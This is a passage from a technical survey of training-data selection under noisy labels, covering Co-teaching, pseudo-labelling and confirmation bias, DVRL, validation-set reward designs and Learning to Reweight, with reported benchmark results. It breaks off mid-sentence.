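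Choosing high-loss examples instead doesn't help. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) tested selectors on CIFAR-100 with a fifth of the labels randomised, and those driven by high loss kept choosing the same mislabelled images.

Rare examples can make up much of what a low-loss rule drops. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) calculates this for Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, 95% of which show the bird against the expected background, such as a waterbird on water. Suppose that early in training the classifier's prediction follows the background in 98% of cases. It then misclassifies 98% of the unusual photographs and 2% of the others, so the unusual 5% account for about 72% of its errors, even if every label is correct. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that networks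 fit such minority examples by memorising them, which is also how they fit wrong labels. This helps explain why the loss alone cannot separate the two.

*Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) reports that, in a food dataset with half its labels wrong, about 11% of the correctly labelled examples had a loss above the median for the whole training set. A rule that kept the half of the examples with the lowest loss, to match the noise rate, would discard all of them. The paper's own method, which does not rely on loss alone, kept 56% of them.

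### Two networks that select for each other

Co-teaching starts with two networks of the same design but different random parameters. Training data arrives in batches of 128 images, and for each batch the method does the following:

1. Both networks compute their loss on every image.
2. Each network lists the images with the lowest losses, up to the share currently allowed.
3. Network A takes a training step on B's list, and network B takes one on A's list.

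The share kept in pass T through the data is

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1)

where τ is the share to drop in the end. Han and colleagues set it to the true share of wrong labels, which they knew because they had added the errors themselves. With 45% wrong labels, the networks keep 77.5% of each batch in the fifth pass and 55%, or about 70 images, from the tenth pass on. They can safely use nearly everything at first because they have not yet begun to memorise errors. Later, the rule needs to remove the wrong labels before the networks fit them.

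Exchanging lists slows the feedback loop. A single network that selects a mislabelled image also trains on it, which makes the network more likely to select it again. In Co-teaching, if A selects the image, B trains on it. A trains on it only if B's loss on it falls far enough for B to select it too. Suppose each network wrongly selects 20% of the mislabelled images, independently of the other. Both networks then train on only 4% of the mislabelled images, and just one network trains on another 32%.

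This advantage depends on the networks making different mistakes. Random starting parameters produce different accidental errors, but both networks see the same data. Transparent raincoats are rare in that data, so A and B are both likely to drop them, and exchanging lists will not restore them.

### What the original comparison found

Han and colleagues tested two kinds of artificial label noise. With symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With pair-flip noise, all mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label, as if 45% of raincoats were labelled "jacket". Pair-flip noise is harder because the errors form a pattern that a network can learn. At 45% pair-flip noise, the correct label is only ten percentage points more common than the wrong one. With 50% symmetric noise and ten classes, each wrong label makes up less than 6% of a class's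 labels.

The table shows test accuracy averaged over the last ten passes. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. The MentorNet column is the self-paced version, in which one network selects its own training examples, so the difference between the last two columns roughly measures how much accuracy the second network adds.

| Dataset and wrong labels | Plain training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
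| MNIST, pair-flip 45% | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| MNIST, symmetric 50% | 66.1% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, symmetric 20% | 94.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, pair-flip 45% | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-100, pair-flip 45% | 32.0% | 31.6% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.2% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
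| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 47.6% | 52.1% | 54.2% |

Under symmetric noise, most of the improvement comes from low-loss selection itself, and the second network adds at most three points. It adds over 14 points on CIFAR-10 under pair-flip noise. With 20% symmetric noise, a method that estimates how often each label replaces another and corrects for it outperformed Co-teaching, reaching 84.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.9% on CIFAR-100. Under pair-flip noise, that method's accuracy fell to 6.6% and 1.6%.

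The results also depend heavily on τ. On MNIST with 45% pair-flip noise, accuracy was 66.7% when the method dropped 22.5% of the images, 87.6% when it dropped 45%, 97.9% when it dropped 56%, and 69.5% when it dropped 67.5%. Going from 45% to 56% improved accuracy by more than adding the second network did. Dropping 56% discards some correct examples, but this probably does little harm on MNIST because its ten classes are about equally common and fairly uniform. Han and colleagues suggest estimating an unknown noise rate with a validation set, so in practice the method may need some outside information.

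Even a share that is right on average does not fit every batch. With 45% wrong labels, a random batch of 128 images will usually contain between 46 and 69 of them. If 69 are wrong, only 59 are correct, so a rule that keeps 70 images keeps at least 11 with wrong labels. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* also notes that the noise rate varies between batches and that the right share to drop is hard to estimate.

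Jiang and colleagues had already tried to improve selection differently, by training the selector on checked labels. Using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, they trained a second network to predict whether an image's given label was correct from the image's loss, how that loss compared with a moving average, the label, and how far training had progressed. With 40% noise on CIFAR-10, a large classifier trained with this selector reached 89% accuracy, compared with 85% for self-paced selection and 69% for plain training. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 68%, 55% and 45%, even though the selector had learned from CIFAR-10 labels. The selector still generally gave lower weights to examples with higher losses, so it may not protect rare examples.

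### When the two networks come to agree

The two networks in Co-teaching become more alike as they train. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, compared the networks' output probabilities on MNIST and found that the difference shrank steadily. Once both networks produce nearly the same losses, they select nearly the same examples, so exchanging selections is little different from each network using its own.

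Co-teaching+ keeps the two networks different by first discarding every image in the batch on which they predict the same class. Each network then picks low-loss images from the rest and passes them to the other. On Tiny-ImageNet, average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.2% with 50% symmetric noise and from 45.6% to 47.7% with 20%, but it fell slightly with 45% pair-flip noise, from 27.4% to 26.5%.

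Later tests were less favourable to Co-teaching+. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on seven sets of medical images. A trained classifier picked plausible wrong labels for the images, so the errors depended on what each image looked like. With half the labels wrong, Co-teaching reached 86.5% on tissue images, averaged over the last five passes, and Co-teaching+ reached only 66.1%. On blood cells the figures were 86.2% and 54.6%. Keeping the two networks different therefore doesn't reliably improve results. An image on which they disagree may be informative, but it may also be one that neither has learned to classify.

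### Rare classes and errors that depend on the image

The tests of 2018 and 2019 mostly used balanced datasets and label errors that did not depend on the individual image. More recent work shows how much the good results depended on these conditions.

Ma and colleagues found the clearest loss of rare classes in a set of skin images with seven classes of very unequal size. With 20% of the labels wrong, Co-teaching kept almost every correctly labelled example of the largest class. Early in training it dropped all the correctly labelled examples of two small classes, and its accuracy on both was zero. These examples had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images in the dataset, so keeping a somewhat larger share of the data would mainly have added mislabelled images. Co-teaching's overall accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 80.0% for plain training.

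With half the labels wrong, Co-teaching had higher overall accuracy than plain training on the same images, 65.7% against 55.4%, even though it did worse in most classes apart from the largest. To isolate the effect of class size, Ma and colleagues also removed tissue images until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. With 20% wrong labels, Co-teaching had beaten plain training in every class of the original set. On the reduced set, it still had higher overall accuracy, 87.6% against 82.5%, but did worse on the small classes.

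On three datasets with real labelling errors, two of eye images and one of chest X-rays, Co-teaching did worse than plain training even on average:

| Dataset | Plain training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Eye images from community screening | 46.4% | 38.3% |
| Larger set of eye images | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 37.1% | 35.3% |

Errors that depend on the image can defeat low-loss selection without any rare classes. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, degraded CIFAR-10 images, for example by adding random speckle, and had four trained models classify them. For each image, the answer of one randomly chosen model became the training label. For comparison, they used an existing dataset in which weaker models had labelled undegraded images. The classifiers in this table trained on the original, undegraded images:

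| Source of the wrong labels | Share wrong | Plain training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models, undegraded images | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Mild speckle | 21.5% | 78.2% | 82.4% |
| Moderate speckle | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% |

At about the same noise rate, Co-teaching can be slightly better than plain training or more than 15 points worse, depending on where the errors come from. With mild speckle it still helped. Islam and colleagues partly attribute the failures to wrong labels being easy to fit, because they may match what a degraded image looks like. That cannot be the whole reason, because the classifiers in the table never saw the degraded images. When the classifiers were trained on the degraded images instead, Co-teaching's accuracy fell to 22.1% for severe loss of contrast but barely changed for moderate speckle.

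A more likely reason, which the paper also discusses, is that the errors are concentrated in one class. Moderate speckle raised the share of images labelled "frog" by 22 percentage points, to roughly a third of the dataset, and only 24% of those images showed frogs. Early in training, a network can lower its loss by predicting "frog" often. Images with that label then have low losses, so both networks select them and train on even more images wrongly labelled "frog". Exchanging lists does not help, because both networks make this mistake.

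Rare groups may also have more wrong labels than common ones. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a test with up to 60% wrong labels in minority groups and none added elsewhere, and describes this challenge as previously overlooked. At 60%, if there are only two classes, the wrong label is more common in the group than the correct one. A network that learns the group's most frequent label will have a low loss on the mislabeled examples and a high loss on the correct ones, so the rule will select the mislabeled examples.

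*XMix* (2026) found that selecting low-loss examples recovered most of the correctly labeled ones at lower noise rates. With 92% to 98% symmetric label noise, however, existing methods selected only a handful of correctly labeled images for some classes, even when the classes were balanced. Adding images that resembled those already selected nearly doubled the number of correctly labeled ones in some cases, though at lower noise rates it sometimes added errors.

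A partial remedy for rare classes is to accept their examples at lower confidence. Ma and colleagues added such thresholds to DISC, a method that selects examples by confidence and corrects some labels. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 57.2% on the screening images, from 54.0% to 68.5% on the larger eye dataset, and from 31.4% to 40.7% on the chest X-rays. All three results were better than plain training. But they also changed the loss function and the early training, so the thresholds may not account for all of the improvement. Class thresholds would not help with the transparent raincoats, because these belong to the large class "raincoat".

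### When the model also supplies the labels

In pseudo-labelling, the network's predictions become the labels for unlabelled examples. Language models that train on their own majority-vote answers use the same principle. A network trained this way can create wrong labels and then learn from them, whereas low-loss selection can only keep wrong labels that are already in the dataset. Researchers use the term "confirmation bias" when a network fits its own incorrect predictions and grows more confident in them.

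*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) studied this on CIFAR-10, mainly with 500 or 4,000 labelled images. The network first trains for ten passes on the labelled images alone. It then predicts class probabilities for the unlabelled images, trains on these predictions as if they were labels, and updates them after every pass. If it gives a picture of a cat a 70% probability of being a dog, that prediction becomes the target for the next pass. Another term in the loss rewards concentrating the probability on one class, which can turn 70% into near certainty.

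True labels could correct such errors, but there are too few of them. With 500 labelled images, a batch of 100 includes only about one of them on average, so the network mostly learns to reproduce its own predictions. Arazo and colleagues used two safeguards. The first guarantees at least 16 labelled images in every batch. The other, called mixup, trains the network on blends of two images and their labels:

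x = δx₁ + (1 − δ)x₂

y = δy₁ + (1 − δ)y₂

where δ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend of 60% cat and 40% dog has a label with the same proportions, which discourages the network from being certain about everything. The table shows the share of validation images it misclassified:

| Safeguards | 500 labelled images | 4,000 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
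| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

With 500 labels, each safeguard alone removed between a third and two fifths of the errors, and together they removed about three quarters. With 4,000 labels, there was much less bias, and the guaranteed minimum made little difference. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias gets worse with fewer labels, and that more accurate pseudo-labels at the start of training reduce it.

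Arazo and colleagues tracked the bias directly by measuring how certain the network was when it was wrong. For each misclassified image, they averaged −log p over all ten classes. This average is 2.3 if the network spreads its probability evenly and about 4.2 if it gives 91% to one wrong class and 1% to each of the others. It rose sharply during training without the safeguards, and mixup kept it lower. Computing it requires the true labels, so a developer could track it only on images whose labels have been checked.

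How well the safeguards worked depended on the network. With 500 labels and a different architecture, the same combination gave an error of 29.5%. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and more varied image distortions reduced this to 10.9%. The experiments also used balanced classes, and the method includes a term that pushes the average prediction towards equal shares for every class. In a dataset with rare classes, that term would push towards the wrong proportions.

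Whether pseudo-labels help depends on the network's initial accuracy. Training on 4,000 labelled images alone gave a test error of 19.3%, while unprotected pseudo-labelling gave a validation error of 11.4%, which seems to be a clear improvement. With 500 labels, training on the labelled images alone gave 43.6%, lower than the 52.4% for unprotected pseudo-labelling. The comparison is inexact because the training on labelled images alone also used dropout and more varied distortions. *The Rich Get Richer* (2021) describes a similar difference between groups within one dataset. Groups that the network already classifies well receive mostly correct pseudo-labels and improve further, while groups with low initial accuracy receive more wrong ones and can end up worse than without pseudo-labelling.

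## A selector rewarded on held-out examples: Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning

Low-loss selection and pseudo-labelling both fail when the classifier is confidently wrong, because neither checks its predictions against anything outside the classifier. One remedy is to hold back some labelled examples and reward the selector for how well the classifier does on them. Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019) built such a selector, DVRL, in *Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning*. An earlier selector of this kind chose training videos from web searches.

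### Choosing web videos by their effect on accuracy

*Learning to Learn from Noisy Web Videos* (Yeung, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2017) aims to train classifiers for human actions such as bobsleigh or netball without anyone having to label videos of each one. A YouTube search for an action returns many videos, but some show something else. The selector picks 20 groups of five videos from the search results, one group at a time. After each pick, the classifier trains on everything picked so far, and the reward is the change in its accuracy on videos that people had labelled.

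The selector learns through Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the long-term reward of each option. Its only information about the videos comes from histograms of the classifier's scores. A group with uniformly high scores probably resembles what the classifier has already learned. A group with mixed scores may add variety or may be irrelevant, and the selector learns from the reward how much of that risk to take.

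Yeung and colleagues trained the selector on 300 actions and tested it on 105 others, for which it had no labels. This is a harder test than new videos of the same actions, because accidental features of the labelled bobsleigh videos help little in choosing netball videos. Classifiers trained on 100 selected videos per action reached a mean average precision of 77.0 out of 100, a score that is high when a classifier ranks videos of the action above all others. A greedy classifier that kept adding the groups it scored highest reached 74.8, and one trained only on the first ten search results reached 64.3. The gain over the greedy classifier is modest, but the greedy classifier also showed a clear feedback loop. For bobsleigh, it picked some clips from a Winter Olympics video game, trained on them, and then picked more and more video games. The trained selector went back to choosing videos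 of real bobsleigh.

### One round of DVRL

DVRL decides on individual examples, and it makes thousands of decisions before each reward. One round goes as follows:

1. The selector, a small neural network, takes 2,000 random training examples with their labels and gives each one a probability wᵢ.
2. A random draw keeps example i (sᵢ = 1) with probability wᵢ and drops it (sᵢ = 0) otherwise.
3. The classifier makes 200 updates on random batches of 256 from the 2,000. Dropped examples have no effect on these updates.
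4. The classifier's average loss on the validation set, L, becomes the selection signal.
5. The selector's parameters φ change by the policy-gradient rule.
6. A moving average of the validation loss, δ, takes in the new value.

The last two steps are

φ ← φ − β (L − δ) ∇ log π(s)

δ ← 0.95 δ + 0.05 L

Here β is a step size and π(s) is the probability of the whole draw, the product of wᵢ for every kept example and 1 − wᵢ for every dropped one. If L is below its recent average, the bracket is negative and the update makes the same choices more likely. If L is above that average, the update makes them less likely.

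Because a loss is never negative, every update without δ would make the sampled choices less likely, as in Feng and colleagues' sentence selector. Suppose L is 0.99 after a good draw and 1.01 after a bad one. The two updates would be almost equally large, and the selector would have to learn from the 2% difference between them. With δ = 1, the multipliers are −0.01 and +0.01, so good and bad draws push in opposite directions. Subtracting a number that does not depend on the current draw leaves the average update unchanged, because ∇ log π averages to zero over all possible draws. It only reduces noise, here by a factor of about 100.

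A moving average is a crude baseline, though. δ starts at zero, and if L were constant, it would reach only 64% of L after 20 rounds. It also lags behind a changing loss. If L falls by 0.01 per round as the classifier improves, δ settles 0.20 above the current loss, and nearly every selection then looks good, whatever examples it contains. Starting from a classifier already trained on all the data, as Yoon and colleagues suggest, should reduce this problem.

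The printed algorithm keeps training the same classifier from round to round, so L depends on earlier selections as well as the latest one. Yoon and colleagues mention starting each round from a pre-trained model instead. That would make the reward depend more on the latest selection.

The important change from 2018 is that the reward no longer depends on how well the classifier's predictions match the training labels. If the clothes shop's classifier mistakes raincoats for jackets, correctly labelled raincoats in the validation set raise L, and the selector is rewarded for keeping training examples that correct the mistake. The size of the effect on L depends on how many such raincoats the validation set contains. If its 300 photographs cover ten categories equally and a ninth of the raincoats are transparent, there will be about three transparent ones. Even if the loss on each is 2.0 instead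 of 0.2, they add only 0.018 to the average loss. Other differences between draws could easily hide such a small change.

### One reward for 2,000 choices

In Feng and colleagues' data, a bag held fewer than two sentences on average, so each reward covered only a few choices. Yeung and colleagues gave a reward after every choice. But in DVRL, a useful example gets the same reward as 1,999 others.

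A simple model gives an idea of the noise. Suppose that the selector has a separate parameter for each example and currently keeps each one with probability ½. Keeping example i changes the validation loss by eᵢ, which is +e for harmful examples and −e for helpful ones, and the effects simply add up. With a perfect baseline, the update for example i is then proportional to

(sᵢ − ½) · Σⱼ eⱼ (sⱼ − ½)

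The example's own term is always eᵢ/4, which has the right sign. Each of the other 1,999 terms is +e/4 or −e/4 at random, and the sum of this noise is typically √1999, or about 45, times as large as the example's own term. Over repeated draws, the example's own term adds up steadily while the noise partly cancels, but the example would have to appear in about 2,000 batches before its total matched the noise. In a dataset of 50,000 images, each image appears once every 25 rounds, so this would take 50,000 rounds and ten million classifier updates.

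DVRL can work with far fewer rounds because its selector is a network that applies the same parameters to every example. Take the other extreme, a single parameter that lowers the probability of all harmful examples and raises that of all helpful ones. Its update is proportional to

e · (Σⱼ zⱼ (sⱼ − ½))²

where zⱼ is 1 for harmful examples and −1 for helpful ones. A square is never negative, so in this idealised case every update points the right way. A draw that happens to contain few wrong labels lowers the loss, one with many raises it, and both are evidence for the same rule.

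The selector therefore learns quickly only what many examples have in common. It can learn to recognize labels that do not fit the picture, but it can also learn to keep red dresses if most of the dresses in the validation set happen to be red. A real selector lies between the two extremes, and its reward also varies with the random order of the classifier's training batches. Yoon and colleagues chose the large batch of 2,000 because large batches often make reinforcement learning more stable.

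### Results with 40% wrong labels

The main test used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 40% of the training labels wrong. In the uniform setting the errors were spread across all classes, and the validation set held 1,000 clean images. In the background setting the wrong labels all named one class, and the validation set held ten clean images per class, which is 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100. The table shows accuracy on the clean test images:

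| Training | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images only | 46.6% | 9.9% | 15.9% | 8.1% |
| All noisy images | 68.0% | 50.7% | 59.5% | 37.8% |
| All noisy images, then fine-tuning on the validation images | 78.7% | 54.5% | 82.8% | 54.2% |
| Learning to Reweight | 86.9% | 61.3% | 86.7% | 59.3% |
| DVRL | 89.0% | 66.6% | 88.1% | 60.8% |
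| Only the correctly labelled 60% | 94.1% | 74.6% | 90.7% | 63.5% |

Learning to Reweight, the closest competing method, weights each training example using one gradient step guided by the validation set. DVRL did better in all four settings, by 5.2 points on CIFAR-100 with uniform noise but only by about 1.5 points with background noise.

The fine-tuning row shows how much the clean images improve accuracy without a selector. On CIFAR-10 with background noise, training briefly on 100 of them raised accuracy by 23 points, and DVRL added another five. Selection mattered more with uniform noise, where DVRL added about ten points to the fine-tuned result on CIFAR-10 and twelve on CIFAR-100.

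DVRL came closer to the ideal in another experiment, which trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet. With half the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, accuracy was 82.3% with DVRL, 82.4% with the correctly labelled half alone and 38.3% with all the data. A last layer has few parameters, so 200 updates may bring it close to its best fit for the current selection, which would make the reward a better measure of that selection. Yoon and colleagues did not test this explanation.

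The selector also helped when the training data differed from the target. In one test, models trained on data from three types of store predicted the sales of a fourth type. The selector cut one model's root mean squared percentage error from 77% to 36%. When the same model trained on the fourth type instead, its error was 8.8% without the selector and 8.2% with it. Selecting the most relevant examples from other types of store therefore helped, but much less than training on the right type.

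### How much comes from the validation labels

In the conference version of the paper, Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2020) give the selector an additional input, which they call marginal information. To compute it, they train a separate model on the validation set alone and measure how much its prediction for each training example differs from the given label. They also remove parts of the method one at a time and count how many wrong labels are among the 20% of examples that the selector rates lowest. In each dataset, 20% of the labels are wrong, so a perfect selector would find all of them and a random selector would find a fifth.

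| Version | Blog data | Skin images | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47.3% | 60.2% | 68.1% |
| Continuous weights instead of random draws | 44.9% | 58.3% | 63.7% |
| No moving-average baseline | 45.8% | 56.6% | 62.9% |
| No marginal information | 43.7% | 57.1% | 64.4% |
| Marginal information alone | 43.1% | 55.9% | 62.3% |

The baseline adds between 1.5 and 5.2 points. The last two rows are more surprising, because marginal information alone finds almost as many errors as a selector trained by reinforcement learning without it. This method compares each label with the prediction of a model trained on the validation set, with no selector or joint training. Combining the two works better, but most of the ability to find wrong labels seems to come from having clean labels. Both versions of the paper report the same accuracies for the test with 40% noise, but only the later one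 describes marginal information as an input, so it is unclear whether those results depend on it.

Yoon and colleagues also varied the size of the validation set, again with 20% wrong labels. On three datasets, 100 to 400 examples gave reasonable results, and on Adult, a two-class set of census records, ten were enough. With enough validation examples, checking the 13% of Adult records that the selector rated lowest found half of the errors, close to the 10% that a perfect ranking would require. But this experiment measures how well the selector ranks training examples, and the errors were random. Random errors harm the classifier's predictions for nearly every validation example, so even a few examples can reveal them. Ten examples could hardly show whether the selection neglects a rare group.

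The accuracies in the first table were measured on test images that influenced neither model. They therefore establish that the classifier's improvement carries over to new images from the same source, and that DVRL's lead over Learning to Reweight was not just a better fit to the validation images. They do not show that the selector avoided validation overfitting, because it could have fitted many quirks of the 1,000 validation images and still removed enough wrong labels to improve the classifier overall. Measuring the overfitting would require comparing validation and test loss throughout training, but the published learning curves show only validation loss. The validation and test images were also equally clean and came from the same collection, so the results cannot show how the method performs when the validation labels contain errors or the shop's customers send a different kind of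 photograph.

When no trustworthy validation set exists, one alternative is cross-validation, which trains a model on part of the training data and tests it on the rest. *Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set* (Jahagirdar et al., 2024) replaced the validation score in existing methods with the cross-validation error of a simple model. The modified methods generally matched or beat the originals.

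### Independent benchmarks

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenDataVal*, compared eleven methods of scoring training examples, including DVRL. They gave each method 1,000 training examples and a logistic regression classifier, flipped between 5% and 20% of the labels, and repeated each experiment 50 times. Data-OOB was clearly the best at finding the flipped labels. It trains many models on random samples of the data and compares each example's label with the predictions of the models that were not trained on that example.

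DVRL was in the second group, well above chance. So was Data Shapley, which scores an example by its average contribution to many training sets. DVRL had consistently beaten Data Shapley in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. When the noise was in the inputs instead of the labels, DVRL did no better than random scores. It was better at identifying harmful examples than helpful ones. Training on its lowest-rated examples gave poor classifiers, as expected, but the effect of removing its highest-rated examples varied widely between datasets.

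Wibiral, Belaid and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests in *LossVal*, using small neural networks on six classification and six regression datasets. For wrong labels in classification, DVRL's F1 score was 0.23, compared with 0.54 for their own method, LossVal, and 0.36 for the next best. In regression, where most of the older methods found almost nothing, DVRL scored 0.25 and LossVal 0.46. DVRL was also the best at identifying the least useful regression examples. Wibiral and colleagues were promoting their own method and tuned its learning rate, but ran the others with the benchmark's settings.

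These results are worse than the original ones, partly because they measure something different. Yoon and colleagues counted the errors among the lowest-rated examples, which requires only a good ranking. Jiang, Liang and colleagues split the scores into two clusters and treated the lower one as noise, so a selector that ranks examples well but leaves no clear gap between good and bad ones does poorly. The settings may also matter, since OpenDataVal's documentation gives a default selector batch of 32 examples, compared with 2,000 in the original.

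### A selector that filters its own validation set

In DVRL the selector cannot change the examples on which its reward depends. Saeed, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning image quality assessment by reinforcing task amenable data selection*, deliberately gave up this protection in two of their three designs. They worked with 6,712 ultrasound images from 259 prostate patients. A classifier predicted whether an image showed the prostate, and a second model outlined the gland. A selector gave each image a quality score h between 0 and 1, and images with higher scores were more likely to enter training. After training, they also used the score to reject images on which the predictor would probably fail.

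The three rewards differ in how they treat the M validation images, where lⱼ is the predictor's loss on image j:

- Fixed: R = −(1/M) Σ lⱼ, on a validation set from which people had removed unsuitable images.
- Weighted: R = −(1/M) Σ hⱼ lⱼ, on an unfiltered validation set, with the selector's own scores as weights.
- Selector-filtered: the average of −lⱼ over the images that remain after the selector removes a set share with the lowest scores.

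With the second and third rewards, the selector can raise its reward without any change in the predictor. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on 90 validation images and 1.5 on ten hard ones, for an average of 0.24. Dropping five of the hard images lowers the average to 0.17, and dropping all ten lowers it to 0.10. The selector-filtered reward limits this gain because the share of rejected images is fixed in advance. The weighted reward can rise further because it divides by M rather than by the sum of the scores, so it reaches its maximum of zero if the selector scores every image at zero. Saeed and colleagues therefore require the average score to stay above a positive minimum, although their pseudocode has no step that enforces this.

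A low score also makes an image less likely to enter training. If the predictor fails on an unusual kind of image, the selector can lower the scores of all such images. The predictor then trains on fewer of them, and its failures on them count for less. This is the same feedback loop as in low-loss selection, except that the validation set can no longer reveal it.

For ultrasound, however, the purpose is to reject hard images. The operator has the probe in place and can take another image immediately, so accuracy on the accepted images is a sensible goal if the rejection rate is acceptable. This argument fails if an image is hard because of the patient's anatomy rather than a poor scan. A new image of the same patient would then be rejected too, and the accuracy figures would leave out the patients for whom the predictor works worst.

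The table gives the results on 1,000 test images from 38 other patients. The selectors removed 5% of the images for classification and 15% for outlining. The Dice score measures, from 0 to 1, how much the predicted outline overlaps the hand-drawn one. Kappa measures how closely the selector agreed with people about which images were unsuitable, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

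| Reward | Accuracy | Dice score | Kappa, classification | Kappa, outlining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selector | 0.897 | 0.815 | – | – |
| Fixed | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Weighted | 0.926 | 0.893 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Selector-filtered | 0.913 | 0.865 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

All three selectors beat the baseline (p < 0.001 in paired t-tests), and the one trained with the selector-filtered reward did worse than the other two (also p < 0.001). The fixed and weighted rewards did not differ significantly (p = 0.06 for classification and 0.49 for outlining). Saeed and colleagues conclude that a selector can learn image quality without human quality labels.

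But each selector's score covers only the test images it accepted, while the baseline's covers all 1,000. The baseline's 89.7% accuracy means roughly 103 errors. If 41 of the 50 rejected images were among those errors, the unchanged baseline would also reach 93.5% on the remaining 950. Matching the selector-filtered result of 91.3% would take only 20 such errors among the 50. The t-tests make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't show whether the predictor was better or the images were easier. Distinguishing the two requires scoring both predictors on the same images, once on all of them and once on the accepted ones.

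The selector agreed less with people as it gained more control over its own reward. That alone is not a fault, because an image can look poor and still be easy to classify, and the weighted reward scored about as well as the fixed one despite lower agreement. But in most cases, accuracy on the accepted images rose at first as the selector rejected more, peaked at a rejection rate between 5% and 20%, and then fell. If the selector had ranked the images correctly by difficulty, accuracy should have kept rising. Saeed and colleagues leave the cause open and list overfitting of the reinforcement learning among the possibilities.

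### Choosing clusters with a small proxy model

Jha, Gupta and Nandi's selector for language-model training avoids sharing one reward among thousands of choices and filtering its own validation set. Jha and colleagues first sort the training data into 64 clusters of similar texts. The selector then adds one cluster at a time and gets a reward after each. If it may keep a sixteenth of the clusters, it picks four, which it can do in only 635,376 ways. But it can only add whole clusters, so it has to take the wrong labels in a cluster along with the right ones. In their hate-speech dataset of about a million examples, an average cluster holds about 16,000.

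The reward comes from a proxy, a language model with 600 million parameters that stands in for the final model with 1.5 billion. For each candidate selection, the proxy trains on 64 examples per cluster. If its validation loss falls from L₁ to L₂ when a cluster joins the selection, the published formula for the reward simplifies to

R = 2 ln(L₁ / L₂)

so halving the loss always earns the same reward, about 1.39. The final model trains only after the selection is complete. Its mistakes therefore cannot influence the selector, but the selector learns what helps the smaller model.

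Jha and colleagues compared three rewards on app reviews, and only validation accuracy led to a better final model than training on all the reviews. With the settings that worked best, the final model reached 68.4% with validation accuracy as the reward, 65.6% with validation loss and 64.4% with training loss. Training on all the reviews gave 68.1%.

They tested seven learned selectors on four datasets, each with about 5% of the data:

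| Dataset | All data | Random 5% | Learned selectors, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 64.8% | 54.2% | 35.3% to 57.6% |
| App reviews | 68.1% | 58.3% | 56.5% to 68.4% |
| Hate speech | 83.2% | 72.6% | 50.5% to 94.0% |
| MMLU | 49.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% to 45.7% |

The best result, 94.0% on hate speech, is 10.8 points better than training on all the data. But the best selector varied by dataset, and a developer who picks it by its test accuracy is using the test set as a validation set. Nine of the 28 results are below random selection, although Jha and colleagues write that all the learned policies consistently beat it. Only three of the seven selectors did better than a random 5% when averaged over the four datasets.

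The choice of proxy also made a large difference. One selector reached 88.0% on hate speech with a proxy of 125 million parameters but only 73.1% with the larger proxy, which should have resembled the final model more closely. In a separate comparison with the smaller proxy, the learned selectors beat random selection when they kept 1/16 or 1/8 of the data, but they added about an hour of training. When they kept 1/32, they took longer than random selection and did no better.

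## One learned weight per training example: why joint training keeps so few

DVRL gives every choice in a draw of 2,000 examples the same reward, whereas methods that follow the hypergradient get separate information about each example. But if hypergradient updates accumulate while the classifier is still training, a few examples can end up with nearly all the weight. This is known as weight concentration, and it can happen even when every label is correct and the validation set is large.

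### Learning to Reweight

*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) starts from a conflict between two older rules. Selecting examples with low loss guards against wrong labels, while selecting those with high loss favours rare classes. Neither rule is enough for a dataset with both wrong labels and rare classes, so the paper uses a small clean validation set to set the example weights.

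For each batch of 100 training images, their method does the following:

1. Every image starts with a weight of zero.
2. The method calculates how the validation loss after one trial step would change if each image's weight rose slightly above zero.
3. Images that would lower the validation loss get a weight in proportion to their effect, and all others get zero.
4. The method divides the weights by their sum, and the classifier takes a real training step with them.

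The second step compares two gradients. The gradient gᵢ is the direction in which the classifier's parameters would have to move to raise the loss on image i fastest, and training moves them the opposite way. The validation gradient g_val is the same for the average validation loss. If the two point in similar directions, a training step on image i also lowers the validation loss. Their dot product measures this:

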